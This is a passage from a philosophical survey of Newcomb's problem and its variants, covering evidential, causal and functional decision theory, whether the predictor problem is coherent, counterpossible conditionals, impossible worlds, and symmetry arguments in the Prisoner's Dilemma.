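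One-boxers can accept what Wells says about the eye-colour game. The players know their own eye colour, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about the money, and EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent does not know what the scan showed. According to one published analysis of the taunt, the two sides are deadlocked because they disagree about how to compare two people fairly. A fair comparison should hold fixed everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. But two-boxers think a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, while one-boxers also count what it is evidence for. So only two-boxers have to give both players the same opaque box before comparing them. Schwarz likewise admits that he cannot defend his own standard of comparison without begging the question, but thinks nobody else can either.

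Ahmed argues that the fairness reply creates a problem in other cases. In examples that Harry Frankfurt made famous, someone acts for his own reasons, but an onlooker would have stepped in if he had been about to do anything else. Many philosophers say that he could not have done otherwise. Ahmed thinks some of these examples involve prediction in a way that lets us treat them as Newcomb problems. If so, a two-boxer who appeals to people's opportunities will have to say that the person in the example had certain opportunities after all.

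Wells tries to break the deadlock with a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT's followers still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor guesses whether she will pay, then sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set it. She can look at the light before she decides about the box, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, EDT assesses her options as follows.

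| What she sees | V(pay for the box) | V(take it for free) |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, paying is a sure sign of the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off if he had expected her to pay for a bill. An EDT follower who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A CDT follower looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 a game on average. As Wells notes, this does not refute Lewis's proof, because the game does not richly pre-reward any one choice.

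Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example, and in each of them EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's complaint that the two agents have different evidence at the start, since each knows which theory she will follow later. A follower of CDT who expected to pay for the box would also spend $2,000 to avoid the light. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem have different expectations too, because a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. Ahmed's complaint also seems to excuse only the first decision, since the agent has to protect herself from a later purchase that EDT would recommend.

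Weatherson's own example avoids the complaint. The agent sees how a coin has landed and says "up" or "down" to a demon, who has predicted what she would say for each result and now guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, every theory recommends "up". If it landed tails, the expected payoffs are:

| | Demon expected "up" | Demon expected "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "down" | 22 | 44 |

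With a reliable demon, EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends "down". Gallow's version of CDT compares the row totals, 74 and 66, and recommends "up". A follower of EDT therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and averages 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "up", so the demon has to guess at random. She gets 400 when the coin lands heads and he guesses tails, and averages 127. But if we replace the 400 with any positive amount below 60, EDT's followers do better, although neither recommendation changes. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT should give up the taunt, because it supports different theories in different games.

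### Wealth and wasted wealth

Gallow's dialogue explores what a two-boxer could mean by a fair comparison. Erica, a one-boxer, thinks we should imagine each person making the same choice many times and see who ends up richer on average. Chloe, a two-boxer, first suggests a version of ratifiability, on which a choice is irrational if choosing differently would have earned more in the same long run. This makes one-boxing irrational. But it also leaves no rational choice, as with the man in Damascus, in a game where $100 is behind whichever of two doors the predictor did not expect the player to open.

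Chloe then considers opening each door half the time. She calculates that this would earn her an average of $50, but Erica points out that she has ignored the predictor's accuracy. If he can predict which door she will open on each particular occasion with 80% accuracy, she will average only $20. Chloe could calculate her winnings as though nobody could predict her, but she admits that she will never face a long run like that.

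Chloe's final proposal restates Gallow and Barnett's scoring rule in terms of waste. An option wastes money to the extent that the people who choose it would have earned more from the alternative. Both doors waste $60, so she may open either. In the show's version of Newcomb's problem, where the clear box contains $10,000, one-boxing wastes $10,000 and two-boxing wastes nothing. Chloe concludes that being rational means creating wealth with your choices rather than having the most wealth.

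The proposal has an awkward result in another of the show's games. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time. People who take X get an average of $10 when Y would have given them $20, so they waste $10. People who take Y get $20 when X would have given them an average of $90, so they waste $70. Chloe therefore has to take X, although people who do so end up poorer. A two-boxer can usually say that the riches were out of her reach, but Chloe can't, because when X is empty she could have had $20 by taking Y. She can only say that people who take Y usually leave even more behind.

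### Judging the theory instead of the act

Greene wants decision theorists to work more like scientists testing a drug, by varying one thing, holding fixed everything it does not influence, and seeing who does best. If we vary the agent's act in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box stay the same, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we instead vary the decision theory she adopted before the prediction, a theory that recommends one-boxing leads the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. Greene favours the second test. He finds it odd that rationality should hold people back once we allow for differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck.

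This test recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. EDT does not, so the test does not favour EDT. Not every correlation with success counts, either. In the earlier smoking example, adopting a different theory would not remove the predisposition to disease, so the smoker may as well smoke. Greene also excludes problems in which people are rewarded or punished for the theory they hold, so a demon that killed everyone who followed CDT would not count against CDT.

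Two-boxers can reply that adopting a one-boxing theory before the prediction would pay, just as acquiring a one-boxing disposition would, but that this does not make it rational to leave $1,000 behind afterwards. Greene has to say that someone who can see both the million and the $1,000 should leave the $1,000, because the people who find the million are those whose theories recommend doing so. His test also does not apply when the prediction came too early for the agent's theory to influence it, for example before she was born. Greene says that such a case does not measure how well decision theories work. A one-boxer who thinks that the date of the prediction is irrelevant will need a different argument.

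### Is Newcomb's problem itself impossible?

Lewis's second predictor turned out to be impossible, although his policy sounds clear enough. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue that Newcomb's problem is defective too. To face it, the agent must believe that the predictor has guessed how many boxes she will take in certain circumstances, and we have to specify those circumstances. If she has no belief about a prediction in them, she should obviously take both boxes, and the problem is trivial. So they must be circumstances in which she believes that he has guessed how many boxes she will take, but that belief is also about a choice in certain circumstances, which we have to specify in turn. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

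A prediction can be about a particular act, however, without describing the circumstances in full. The predictor can write down how many boxes the agent will carry out of the room on Tuesday, and the agent can understand what he has done without listing all her own beliefs about it. Similarly, I can guess how a friend will answer a letter and tell her in the letter that I have guessed. Maitzen and Wilson also argue that if we stop the regress, "how many boxes you will take" must simply mean "two". But an agent can believe that the predictor has written down how many boxes she will take without yet believing that he has written "two".

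They consider replacing the prediction with conditional probabilities, so that the agent merely thinks the million is likely given that she takes one box and unlikely given that she takes both. They answer that a rational agent will give one-boxing a probability of zero unless she accepts these conditional probabilities, and that she can accept them only if she gives one-boxing a probability above zero. This makes the two attitudes depend on each other, but she can still have both. She can be undecided, with a credence of 0.5 that she will take one box, and think the million is 99% likely if she does and 1% likely if she doesn't. Those credences are consistent and fit the full description of her in Newcomb's problem. With Lewis's second predictor, no credences fit the story if she is still deliberating and knows which choice EDT forbids.

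## Supposing that the norm itself were different

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty may say, "If one-boxing were rational, I would be rich." Suppose she means one-boxing in this same problem, by someone with her beliefs about the set-up and her desire for money. If she thinks that an agent's grounds settle what is rational, and do so in the same way in every possible world, then on her own view she is supposing something impossible. Yet she seems to have said something we could agree or disagree with.

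### True, and so is the opposite

Stalnaker's and Lewis's rules make every counterpossible true, so her remark is true, and so is "If one-boxing were rational, I would still be poor." Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* quotes Lewis's suggestion that we may respond to an impossible antecedent with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

This makes the remark useless as a premise, because anyone who accepts it on the ground that its antecedent is impossible must also accept the opposite premise. She might use the remark to argue that the true principles of rational choice have cost her a million, or even that principles with such a cost cannot be the true ones. But someone could also use the opposite premise to argue that the principles make no difference to her wealth.

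In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) defends the standard rules but denies that they make counterpossibles uninformative. On these rules, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, because the theorem is a necessary truth. Andrew Wiles still could not have used this conditional to shorten his proof of the theorem, since a proof may rely only on what mathematicians can already establish. Similarly, the two-boxer cannot use her premise to persuade anyone undecided about Newcomb's problem if her only reason for it is that one-boxing could not be rational.

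A speaker who knows only that one-boxing could not be rational would do better to say so than to say what would follow if it were. Williamson makes this point about "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor". Someone who knows only that nobody can square the circle should say that instead, because mentioning politics suggests that she knows of some connection between geometry and high office.

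We can sometimes learn something from a counterpossible. If a philosopher we trust says that 2 + 2 would be 5 if one-boxing were rational, we can infer that one-boxing could not be rational, because nothing possible would have an impossible consequence. But it is possible for the two-boxer to be rich, so we can't infer even this from her remark.

### Explaining away the contrary intuition

Williamson's case for the standard rules starts from the plausible principle that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. If A is impossible, it could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. Every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is therefore true.

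Proofs by contradiction give him further support. To show that there is no largest prime, we suppose that p is the largest and consider p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any prime would leave a remainder of 1. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. The proof needs both conditionals, although they have the same antecedent and incompatible consequents. We can put Lewis's proof about the predictor who rewards irrationality in the same way. If the predictor kept to his policy and one-boxing were irrational by EDT's standard, one-boxing would also be rational by that standard.

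Williamson then has to explain why some counterpossibles seem false. He suggests that we usually judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent, asking whether the consequent holds under that supposition, and giving the whole conditional the same verdict. So once we have accepted "if A, then C", we reject "if A, then not C". This method works well when the antecedent is possible, but it misleads us when the antecedent is impossible. We make a similar mistake with "every golden mountain is a valley". It sounds false because every golden mountain would be a mountain, but it is true on the standard logic of "every", since there are no golden mountains and so no exceptions.

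Williamson thinks that when an impossible supposition leads to contradictory conclusions, we accept whichever we reach first. This could explain why people disagree about the two-boxer's remark. Someone who starts by imagining a rational person taking one box will soon infer that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the box, and so will reject "I would still be poor". Someone who starts from the fact that the box on the table is empty will infer that taking only that box would yield nothing, and so will accept the remark.

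Kocurek finds Williamson's explanation incomplete. Many philosophers know that an antecedent is impossible, handle "every" correctly when it applies to nothing, and still judge some counterpossibles false. Williamson also needs to explain how we communicate with counterpossibles if they are all true. People who disagree about necessary truths constantly use them to draw out the consequences of each other's views. A two-boxer may say that if EDT were correct, it would sometimes be rational to pay to avoid free information. She means this as a criticism of EDT, and she would not add that if EDT were correct, it would never be rational to do so. Defenders of the standard rules can reply that she could have made her point with "if EDT is correct", which avoids this difficulty.

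Williamson also thinks that apparently false counterpossibles tend to stop seeming false when we think them through. We can try this with Newcomb's problem. By CDT's standard, no option has a higher U than a rational one. So if one-boxing were rational, p × $1,000,000 would be at least as much as p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Then $0 would be at least as much as $1,000 and, multiplying by a thousand, at least as much as $1,000,000. So the two-boxer would be rich even if she had nothing. By the same arithmetic, millionaires would be no better off than people with nothing, so she would also be poor however much she had.

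This derivation keeps CDT's principle while supposing it to be false. *Against Vacuism* argues that even ordinary counterfactual reasoning requires us to give up background assumptions that conflict with the antecedent, and that counterpossibles seem trivial only when we fail to do this. If so, someone who supposes that one-boxing is rational should give up the principle "maximise U" and leave arithmetic alone. But this reply has to allow for proofs by contradiction, which hold the rest of mathematics fixed to derive an absurdity. Berto, French and colleagues (2018), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, say that mathematicians hold the mathematical facts fixed when they give such proofs, although we need not do so in other conversations. Williamson answers that if context made this difference, we should be able to hear the conditionals in the proof about primes as false, and we can't.

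### What an ordering of impossible worlds must do

Critics of the standard rules usually keep Lewis's account but add impossible worlds, as Daniel Nolan did in 1997. A > C is then true if C holds in all the nearest worlds where A holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. We can think of an impossible world as a set of sentences that could not all be true together. Stalnaker had a single absurd world where everything holds, whereas Nolan and his successors have many impossible worlds, and in most of them only some impossible things are true. For example, the norm can require one-boxing in a world where 2 + 2 is still 4.

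We then have to say which of these worlds are nearest. Kocurek discusses a principle called the Strangeness of Impossibility, on which every possible world is nearer than every impossible one. If the two-boxer says only "if one-boxing were rational", this principle would take us to a possible world where one-boxing is rational for her, such as one where the clear box contains a fine. To reach a world where only the norm is different, she has to mention her grounds in the antecedent or reject the principle.

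Some philosophers deny that a counterfactual with a possible antecedent always takes us to possible worlds, because of examples like "if Lewis were right about possible worlds, his theory of them would be false". Suppose that his theory is necessarily false. He could still have been right by holding a different theory, so the antecedent is possible. But we naturally keep his views as they were and suppose that they were correct, which takes us to an impossible world where his theory is true. In the same way, we may keep the two-boxer's grounds as they are and change the verdict on whether two-boxing is rational.

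Even with her grounds fixed, several worlds are left. Suppose the predictor examined her on Monday and she chose on Tuesday.

| What differs from the actual world | Her choice | Opaque box | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the norm | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| The norm, and her decision just before she acts | One box | Empty | $0 |
| The norm, and her convictions since before Monday | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |

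Her remark is true only if the worlds in the last row are nearer than the others. An ordering modelled on Lewis's priorities would not make them nearer. All three kinds of world contain the same impossible norm, but the first kind matches actual history completely, since nothing in her brain, the predictor's notes or the box conflicts with the new norm. So if impossible worlds behave at all like possible ones, "if one-boxing were rational, I would be rich" is false, and "if one-boxing were rational, I would have made an irrational choice" is true.

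A different ordering of worlds might help her. Williamson describes a proposal by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno in which an impossible world is nearer if fewer of its sentences contradict the background facts that speakers hold fixed. Ties go to the world that preserves more of the implications the speaker could recognise by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that counting will work when worlds contain infinitely many sentences. Even if it does, the result depends on which background facts we choose, and the theory doesn't specify which. She stays poor if they include the empty box, but she may be rich if they include "she does what is rational" and leave out the box and her opinions.

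If we use impossible worlds, the truth of a counterfactual can also depend on how we word its supposition. Williamson points out that if Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, "if Hesperus exploded tonight, the Moon would too" should have the same truth value when we replace "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus". Similarly, a causal decision theorist who thinks that being rational just is maximising U should be able to replace "if one-boxing were rational" with "if one-boxing maximised U". But the second supposition contradicts the arithmetic of the problem, while the first doesn't seem to. So she must either deny that being rational and maximising U are the same property or accept that counterfactuals can be sensitive to wording. Kocurek thinks we can accept the latter, since a sentence can be sensitive to how we represent things without being about our representations.

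### The missing premise about psychology

Changing the norm does not by itself put the million in the box, and this is a difficulty for the two-boxer's remark on any semantics that avoids triviality. The published debate does not seem to state the objection outright, so the following is a reconstruction. To get from her antecedent to her million, she needs something like this:

1. If one-boxing were rational, I would have believed that it was.
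2. If I had believed that it was, I would have been set to take one box.
3. If I had been set to take one box when the predictor examined me, he would have filled the opaque box, and I would be rich.

These premises are about how her opinions respond to the truth, whether she acts on them, and how well the predictor reads her, not about what rationality requires. The last two are plausible if she is strong-willed and formed her opinion before Monday. But we have no obvious reason to accept the first. She takes both boxes because two-boxing dominates, and she would find this argument just as convincing in a world where it failed to show what is rational.

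We could make the same mistake about arithmetic. A short paper also called *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses someone who answered "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". "If 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got that sum right" seems false, because changing the sum doesn't change what he wrote. To make it true, we would have to add that he would have written "13", which is a claim about him. Likewise, the two-boxer answered "two boxes", and supposing that the correct answer is "one box" doesn't change her answer.

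To see which change produces the million, we can vary the norm and her beliefs separately. We assume that she acts on her beliefs, that she has held them since before Monday, and that the predictor is right about her.

| | She believes two-boxing is rational | She believes one-boxing is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxing is rational | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing is rational | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

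The rows are the same. Believing early enough that one-boxing is rational would have made her rich, whether or not the belief was true. So "if I were a convinced one-boxer, I would be rich" may be true on Lewis's ordinary account. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly defend Newcomb's problem against the charge of unfairness by saying that the predictor responds only to the decision he expects, not to how the agent reaches it.

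She may reply that she is rational and would have been so whatever rationality required. This is like saying that the woman at the window would not have jumped without a net. The reply holds her rationality fixed and lets her opinions vary to fit. We can understand her remark this way, but then it means, "If one-boxing were rational and I were still rational, I would be rich." The added condition requires her to have a different mind, and she gets the million because of that difference. She could also mean that she is good at recognising which principles are correct. But her only evidence for this can be that she has recognised the actual ones, and it is hard to see what in her brain would have been different if other principles had been correct.

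The objection applies even if the antecedent is possible. A contingentist, who believes in possible worlds where the same grounds make one-boxing rational, still faces the question of what the agent believes in those worlds. If such a world differs from ours only in its norms, the agent has $1,000 there.

Her remark, "If one-boxing were rational, I would be rich," can be true if the predictor's policy is to reward whichever choice is irrational by the correct standard. Suppose he would have known about the different norm, but she would not. On Monday he would have expected her to take both boxes, which would now be irrational, so he would have left the million for her. She would then have taken both boxes and got $1,001,000. The remark is true here because she would not have done the rational thing. But we still had to add a premise about psychology, this time the predictor's.

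### "If one-boxing is rational"

Someone undecided about Newcomb's problem can say, "If one-boxing is rational, those who see it will be rich." She is talking about how things may actually turn out. Kocurek notes that such a conditional is generally thought to require only that its antecedent may be true for all we know. Her antecedent meets this condition even if one-boxing could not in fact be rational.

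Both camps can accept what she says. One-boxers think that the antecedent is true and that they are among those who see it. Two-boxers who admit they might be wrong can suppose that they are, and agree that people who see the truth will take one box, that the predictor will have expected this, and that these people will find the million. The phrase "those who see it" states the psychological premise that "if one-boxing were rational, I would be rich" leaves out.

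Both camps can accept the conditional, so it does not favour either of them. People who wrongly think that one-boxing is rational will be rich too. Both camps can also accept that if two-boxing is rational, those who see this will mostly get $1,000. To infer from these conditionals that one-boxing is rational, we would have to assume that rational people get rich in this problem, which is the assumption behind the taunt about being smart and not rich.

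The indicative conditional also doesn't imply that a two-boxer will gain anything. If she finds a proof that one-boxing is rational after the predictor has examined her, the opaque box is probably already empty. The conditional should therefore be restricted to those who see that one-boxing is rational before the predictor examines them.

Some sentences with "would" also have a reading of this kind. In an example from Kocurek's survey, a detective narrows the suspects to Jones and Smith, then discovers that Smith was abroad at the time. Asked why she brought in both men, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." She is reporting what her earlier evidence supported, not claiming that Smith would have come home to commit the crime if Jones had not. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles are informative only on such readings, and are trivially true when we use them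 to ask how things would have gone. If Vetter is right, the two-boxer may be recalling a time when she was undecided and thought she might join the rich one-boxers. Her remark would then describe what she once had reason to think, without implying that a different norm would have changed the contents of the box.

### A different output instead of a different norm

In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, the agent supposes a change that does affect whether she gets the million. She treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals as inputs and gives an act. She then supposes that this same function had a different output. The norm stays the same, and under it she should choose whichever output would have the best results.

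Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are working, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. If one gave a different answer because the sum itself were different, the other would too. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that copies of a function give the same output for logical reasons rather than causal ones. So when the agent supposes that her function's output is "one box", she also supposes that the predictor's copy of it gave that output on Monday.

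With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who follows FDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same figures as EDT. But FDT does not take every correlation into account. If two calculators happen to be pink, supposing that one were green gives us no reason to think the other would be a different colour too. The predisposition in the earlier smoking example does not compute the agent's decision either, so supposing that she smokes leaves her risk of disease unchanged.

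A function has only one output for a given input, and it has that output necessarily. If her function gives "one box", there is no possible world where it gives "two boxes" for the same input. Because she relies on the function's output, evaluating the option she does not take requires a counterpossible, which is a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent.

The standard rules would fail badly here. Suppose she knows that her function gives "one box", and someone calculates the value of the other output in the same way as U, using Lewis's semantics. "If it gave 'two boxes', the million would be there" and "if it gave 'two boxes', the million would be missing" are then both true, so each gets a probability of 1. This makes two-boxing worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, more than the $990,000 for one-boxing. If her function gives "two boxes" instead, the same method values one-boxing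 at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so in both cases the option she doesn't take gets the higher value. The weights for the impossible option add up to 2, so they are not probabilities of alternative outcomes. FDT therefore needs a semantics on which some counterpossibles are false.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. That is possible, but the predictor modelled the function she actually has. To make his prediction vary with her choice, she would have to suppose that he predicted as though her actual function behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition. She could instead suppose that she had used the new function since before Monday, so that he would have modelled that one. But this again requires an early miracle, and it does not help if he worked out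 how her function behaves without examining her.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) compared with causal decision theory (CDT). *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, by Kocurek, treats this gap as one of the main challenges to FDT, alongside its counterintuitive results. Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of FDT works around the gap by giving the agent a diagram of which things depend on the output of her function. She changes the output in the diagram and recalculates whatever depends on it. Nobody has shown how to draw the diagram in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

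They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But this comparison seems to fit indicative supposition better, since those mathematicians usually don't know whether the conjecture is false. An FDT agent may be nearly certain that her function gives "one box" and still need to know what would happen if it gave "two boxes", so she needs a kind of supposition that she can still use after she knows the answer.

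Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss earlier attempts to fill the gap with diagrams like these and with searches for proofs. A search for proofs can also make conditionals trivially true. Suppose a program looks for a proof of "if I take one box, I get a certain amount", where the conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. If the program can prove that it will take both boxes, it can prove the conditional for any amount. Worse, it might first find a proof that it would get nothing by taking one box, and take both boxes because of that proof. The conditional would then be true only because the program had acted on it.

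Impossible worlds might supply the missing semantics, but FDT would need a particular ordering of them. Worlds where the agent's function outputs "two boxes" while the predictor's copy of it outputs "one box" must count as more remote than worlds where the two outputs agree. Otherwise FDT would recommend the same choice as CDT. The ordering must also keep unrelated arithmetic unchanged. Looking for such an ordering is more promising than looking for one that makes the two-boxer rich under a different norm. The predictor's copy is meant to give the same output as the agent's function, whereas nothing in the story connects the two-boxer's opinions to the truth about rational choice.

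### Doing without impossible suppositions

A recent proposal for a more pragmatic FDT tries to avoid counterpossibles. The agent starts with what CDT recommends and looks for another process whose behaviour matches her own. The match need not be exact. A foreign calculator that shows "−4" where ours shows "4" still matches ours if we relabel the outputs. If the agent can verify a match and could do better by taking it into account, she does so. Otherwise she follows CDT.

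If the predictor simulates her decision, the simulation matches it, so she takes one box. If he instead looks for a gene that 99.9% of two-boxers have, nothing about the gene varies with what she is told in the way her decisions do, so she takes both. The proposal doesn't need a general account of when two physical systems compute the same function, which critics of FDT had asked for. It also partly answers the question of how to draw the diagram, since the agent should include the connections she can test and use.

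It is less clear that she avoids supposing the impossible. To see whether a match is worth acting on, she has to compare what she would get from each of her possible choices if the simulation matched it. If her decision procedure has only one output in this situation, one side of the comparison still supposes something impossible. On this proposal, every choice she considers but does not make involves a false assumption, which will lead to a contradiction if she reasons about it for long enough. She can stop before that point, as people usually do, and rely on matches that have worked before. This may be good practical advice, but explaining why she should trust her conclusion about the choice she doesn't make still requires an account of what makes one conclusion right and its opposite wrong.

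## Rational players and irrational moves in games

In Newcomb's problem, only one person still has to choose, since the predictor has already acted. In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others choose, and players often predict one another by assuming that everyone is rational. So when we suppose that one player does something irrational, we also have to decide what to suppose about the others, who may have expected her to be rational.

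### The symmetry argument

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. Ann's payoffs come first in the table.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, and the same goes for Bob. But if they both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

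Some people think that the symmetry of the Prisoner's Dilemma makes cooperation rational. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis, who appealed to symmetry in the 1970s. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of thinking "superrationality".

1. Ann and Bob are in the same situation, so reason recommends the same option to both of them.
2. They are both rational, so they will both take the option that reason recommends.
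3. So if cooperation were rational, they would get 2 each, and if defection were rational, they would get 1 each.
4. Getting 2 is better than getting 1.
5. So cooperation is rational.

The first step does not hold for every symmetrical game. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick one of two doors and win a prize only if they pick different ones. They can't both be rationally required to pick the left-hand door, since each would then do better by picking the right-hand one. Perhaps either door is rationally permissible, in which case they may choose differently. But hardly anyone thinks both options are permissible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so we can grant the first step here.

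The problem lies between the third and fifth steps. "If cooperation were rational" and "if defection were rational" suppose different norms for the same game, and at least one of them is a counterpossible if the principles of rational choice could not have been different. By comparing them, we learn which norm would be better for two people who both followed it. But Ann is choosing only her own action, not a norm for both herself and Bob, so she has to consider what would happen if she alone acted differently.

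| Supposition | What Bob does | What Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is rational, and both players do what is rational | Cooperates | 2 |
| The same, except that Ann defects | Cooperates | 3 |
| Defection is rational, and both players do what is rational | Defects | 1 |
| The same, except that Ann cooperates | Defects | 0 |

The symmetry argument compares the first row with the third, but Ann chooses between the first two rows if Bob cooperates, and between the last two if he defects. Even if cooperation were rational and they both knew it, she would get more by defecting alone. The fifth step would need a further principle, that an option is rational if players would do best when it was the rational one. This principle might suit someone making rules for both players, but the argument gives Ann no reason to accept it.

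A defender may reply that Ann can't defect alone, because Bob reasons exactly as she does and will reach the same conclusion. Their similarity does give her evidence about Bob's choice. If she thinks he will match either choice of hers with probability r, then V(cooperate) is 2r and V(defect) is 3 − 2r, so EDT recommends cooperating if r is above 0.75. CDT recommends defecting, since U(defect) is 1 higher whatever her credence that Bob will cooperate. The two theories disagree here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. A defender who relies on the match between the players no longer needs to suppose anything about which option is rational.

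### Believing that the other player will match you

Suppose Ann cooperates because she believes Bob will cooperate if she does and defect if she defects. Bonanno calls a choice rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, Ann's choice is rational, and so was selling one's home in 2011 because a radio preacher said the Rapture was coming in May. Anyone who thinks Ann is irrational must therefore fault her belief about Bob.

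Bonanno imagines that Ann needs hot water and that someone has mislabelled the taps. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water, but she has no reason to think so, and it would be rational for her to turn on the tap marked "hot". Similarly, suppose Bob is a computer that will copy whatever Ann does. She would get more by cooperating, but if she believes he will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect. To judge whether she is rational, we should look at what she believes would happen, not at what would in fact happen.

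We can describe such beliefs in two ways. We can add "I defect" to Ann's beliefs as a supposition, let her revise them, and see what she then believes about Bob. Or we can consider each situation she thinks she may be in, ask what would objectively happen there if she defected, and combine the answers. Bonanno notes that the usual principles of belief revision require only coherence, so they allow Ann to change her mind about Bob when she supposes that she defects. People who call her belief irrational add the condition that she must consider the same choices by Bob possible whichever choice of her own she supposes. Bonanno thinks that when players choose simultaneously, it makes no important difference which description we use to state this condition.

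Without it, we can get strange results. Bonanno discusses Eduardo Zambrano's definition, under which a choice is rational if no alternative is better according to the beliefs the player would have had if she had taken that alternative. We can think of Bonanno's example as two drivers approaching a narrow bridge.

| | Bob gives way | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives way | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Ann drives on | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

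Ann drives on, rightly believing that Bob will do the same, and gets 0 when she could have had 1. Suppose that if she had given way, she would have believed that Bob was giving way too. Given that belief, driving on is worth 4 and giving way only 2, so driving on counts as rational by Zambrano's definition. "If Ann gave way" is now a revised antecedent, since it changes her beliefs as well as her act, and we excuse her actual choice on the basis of beliefs she doesn't have. Zambrano's definition agrees with the usual one if we add that her beliefs about Bob would have been the same had she given way.

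Bonanno doubts, however, that the condition is required. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that players may regard their choices as having a common cause. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggest that a law of nature might make two choices match even though neither influences the other, much like measurements on entangled particles. Nobody objects, moreover, when a third player expects two others to choose alike because they went to the same business school. Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational.

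If Ann follows causal decision theory (CDT), the business school is not enough to justify cooperating. The third player uses one person's choice as evidence about the other's. He need not think that if one of them had chosen differently, the other would have too, since a different choice would not have changed their schooling. Causal decision theorists can accept that Ann treats her own choice as evidence about Bob's and still tell her to defect. The law of nature would be more useful to her, because it might also support the counterfactual. But we would then have to decide whether to hold that law fixed when we suppose that she chooses differently, and an account that allows small miracles would not hold it fixed.

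*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) takes a more general approach, defining rationality so that a player's beliefs about the others' strategies may change if she switches her own. For example, suppose Ann expects Bob to cooperate, but thinks that if she decided to defect, there is a probability q that he would notice and defect too. Defecting is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and cooperating is worth 2, so cooperating is better if q is more than a half. CDT gives the same result, because in this case her decision would influence his.

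### Keeping everyone rational in every world

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, gives a formal version of Hofstadter's reasoning that doesn't depend on symmetry. He assumes that in all possible worlds the players are rational and know each other's strategies. So if Ann had chosen differently, she and Bob would still have been rational, and each would still have predicted the other correctly. Fourny applies this reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

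1. Suppose Ann cooperates, knowing that Bob will defect. She gets 0, but she would have got at least 1 by defecting, whatever he did. So she is irrational, and we can rule out this outcome. By the same reasoning, we can rule out the outcome in which Bob alone cooperates.
2. Suppose they both defect and get 1 each. If Ann had cooperated, she would still have been rational and would have known what Bob was doing. We have ruled out her cooperating while he defects, so he would have cooperated and she would have got 2. So she is irrational to defect.
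3. Suppose they both cooperate and get 2 each. If Ann had defected, Bob would have known this and would still have been rational, so he would have defected too. She would have got only 1, so she is rational to cooperate.

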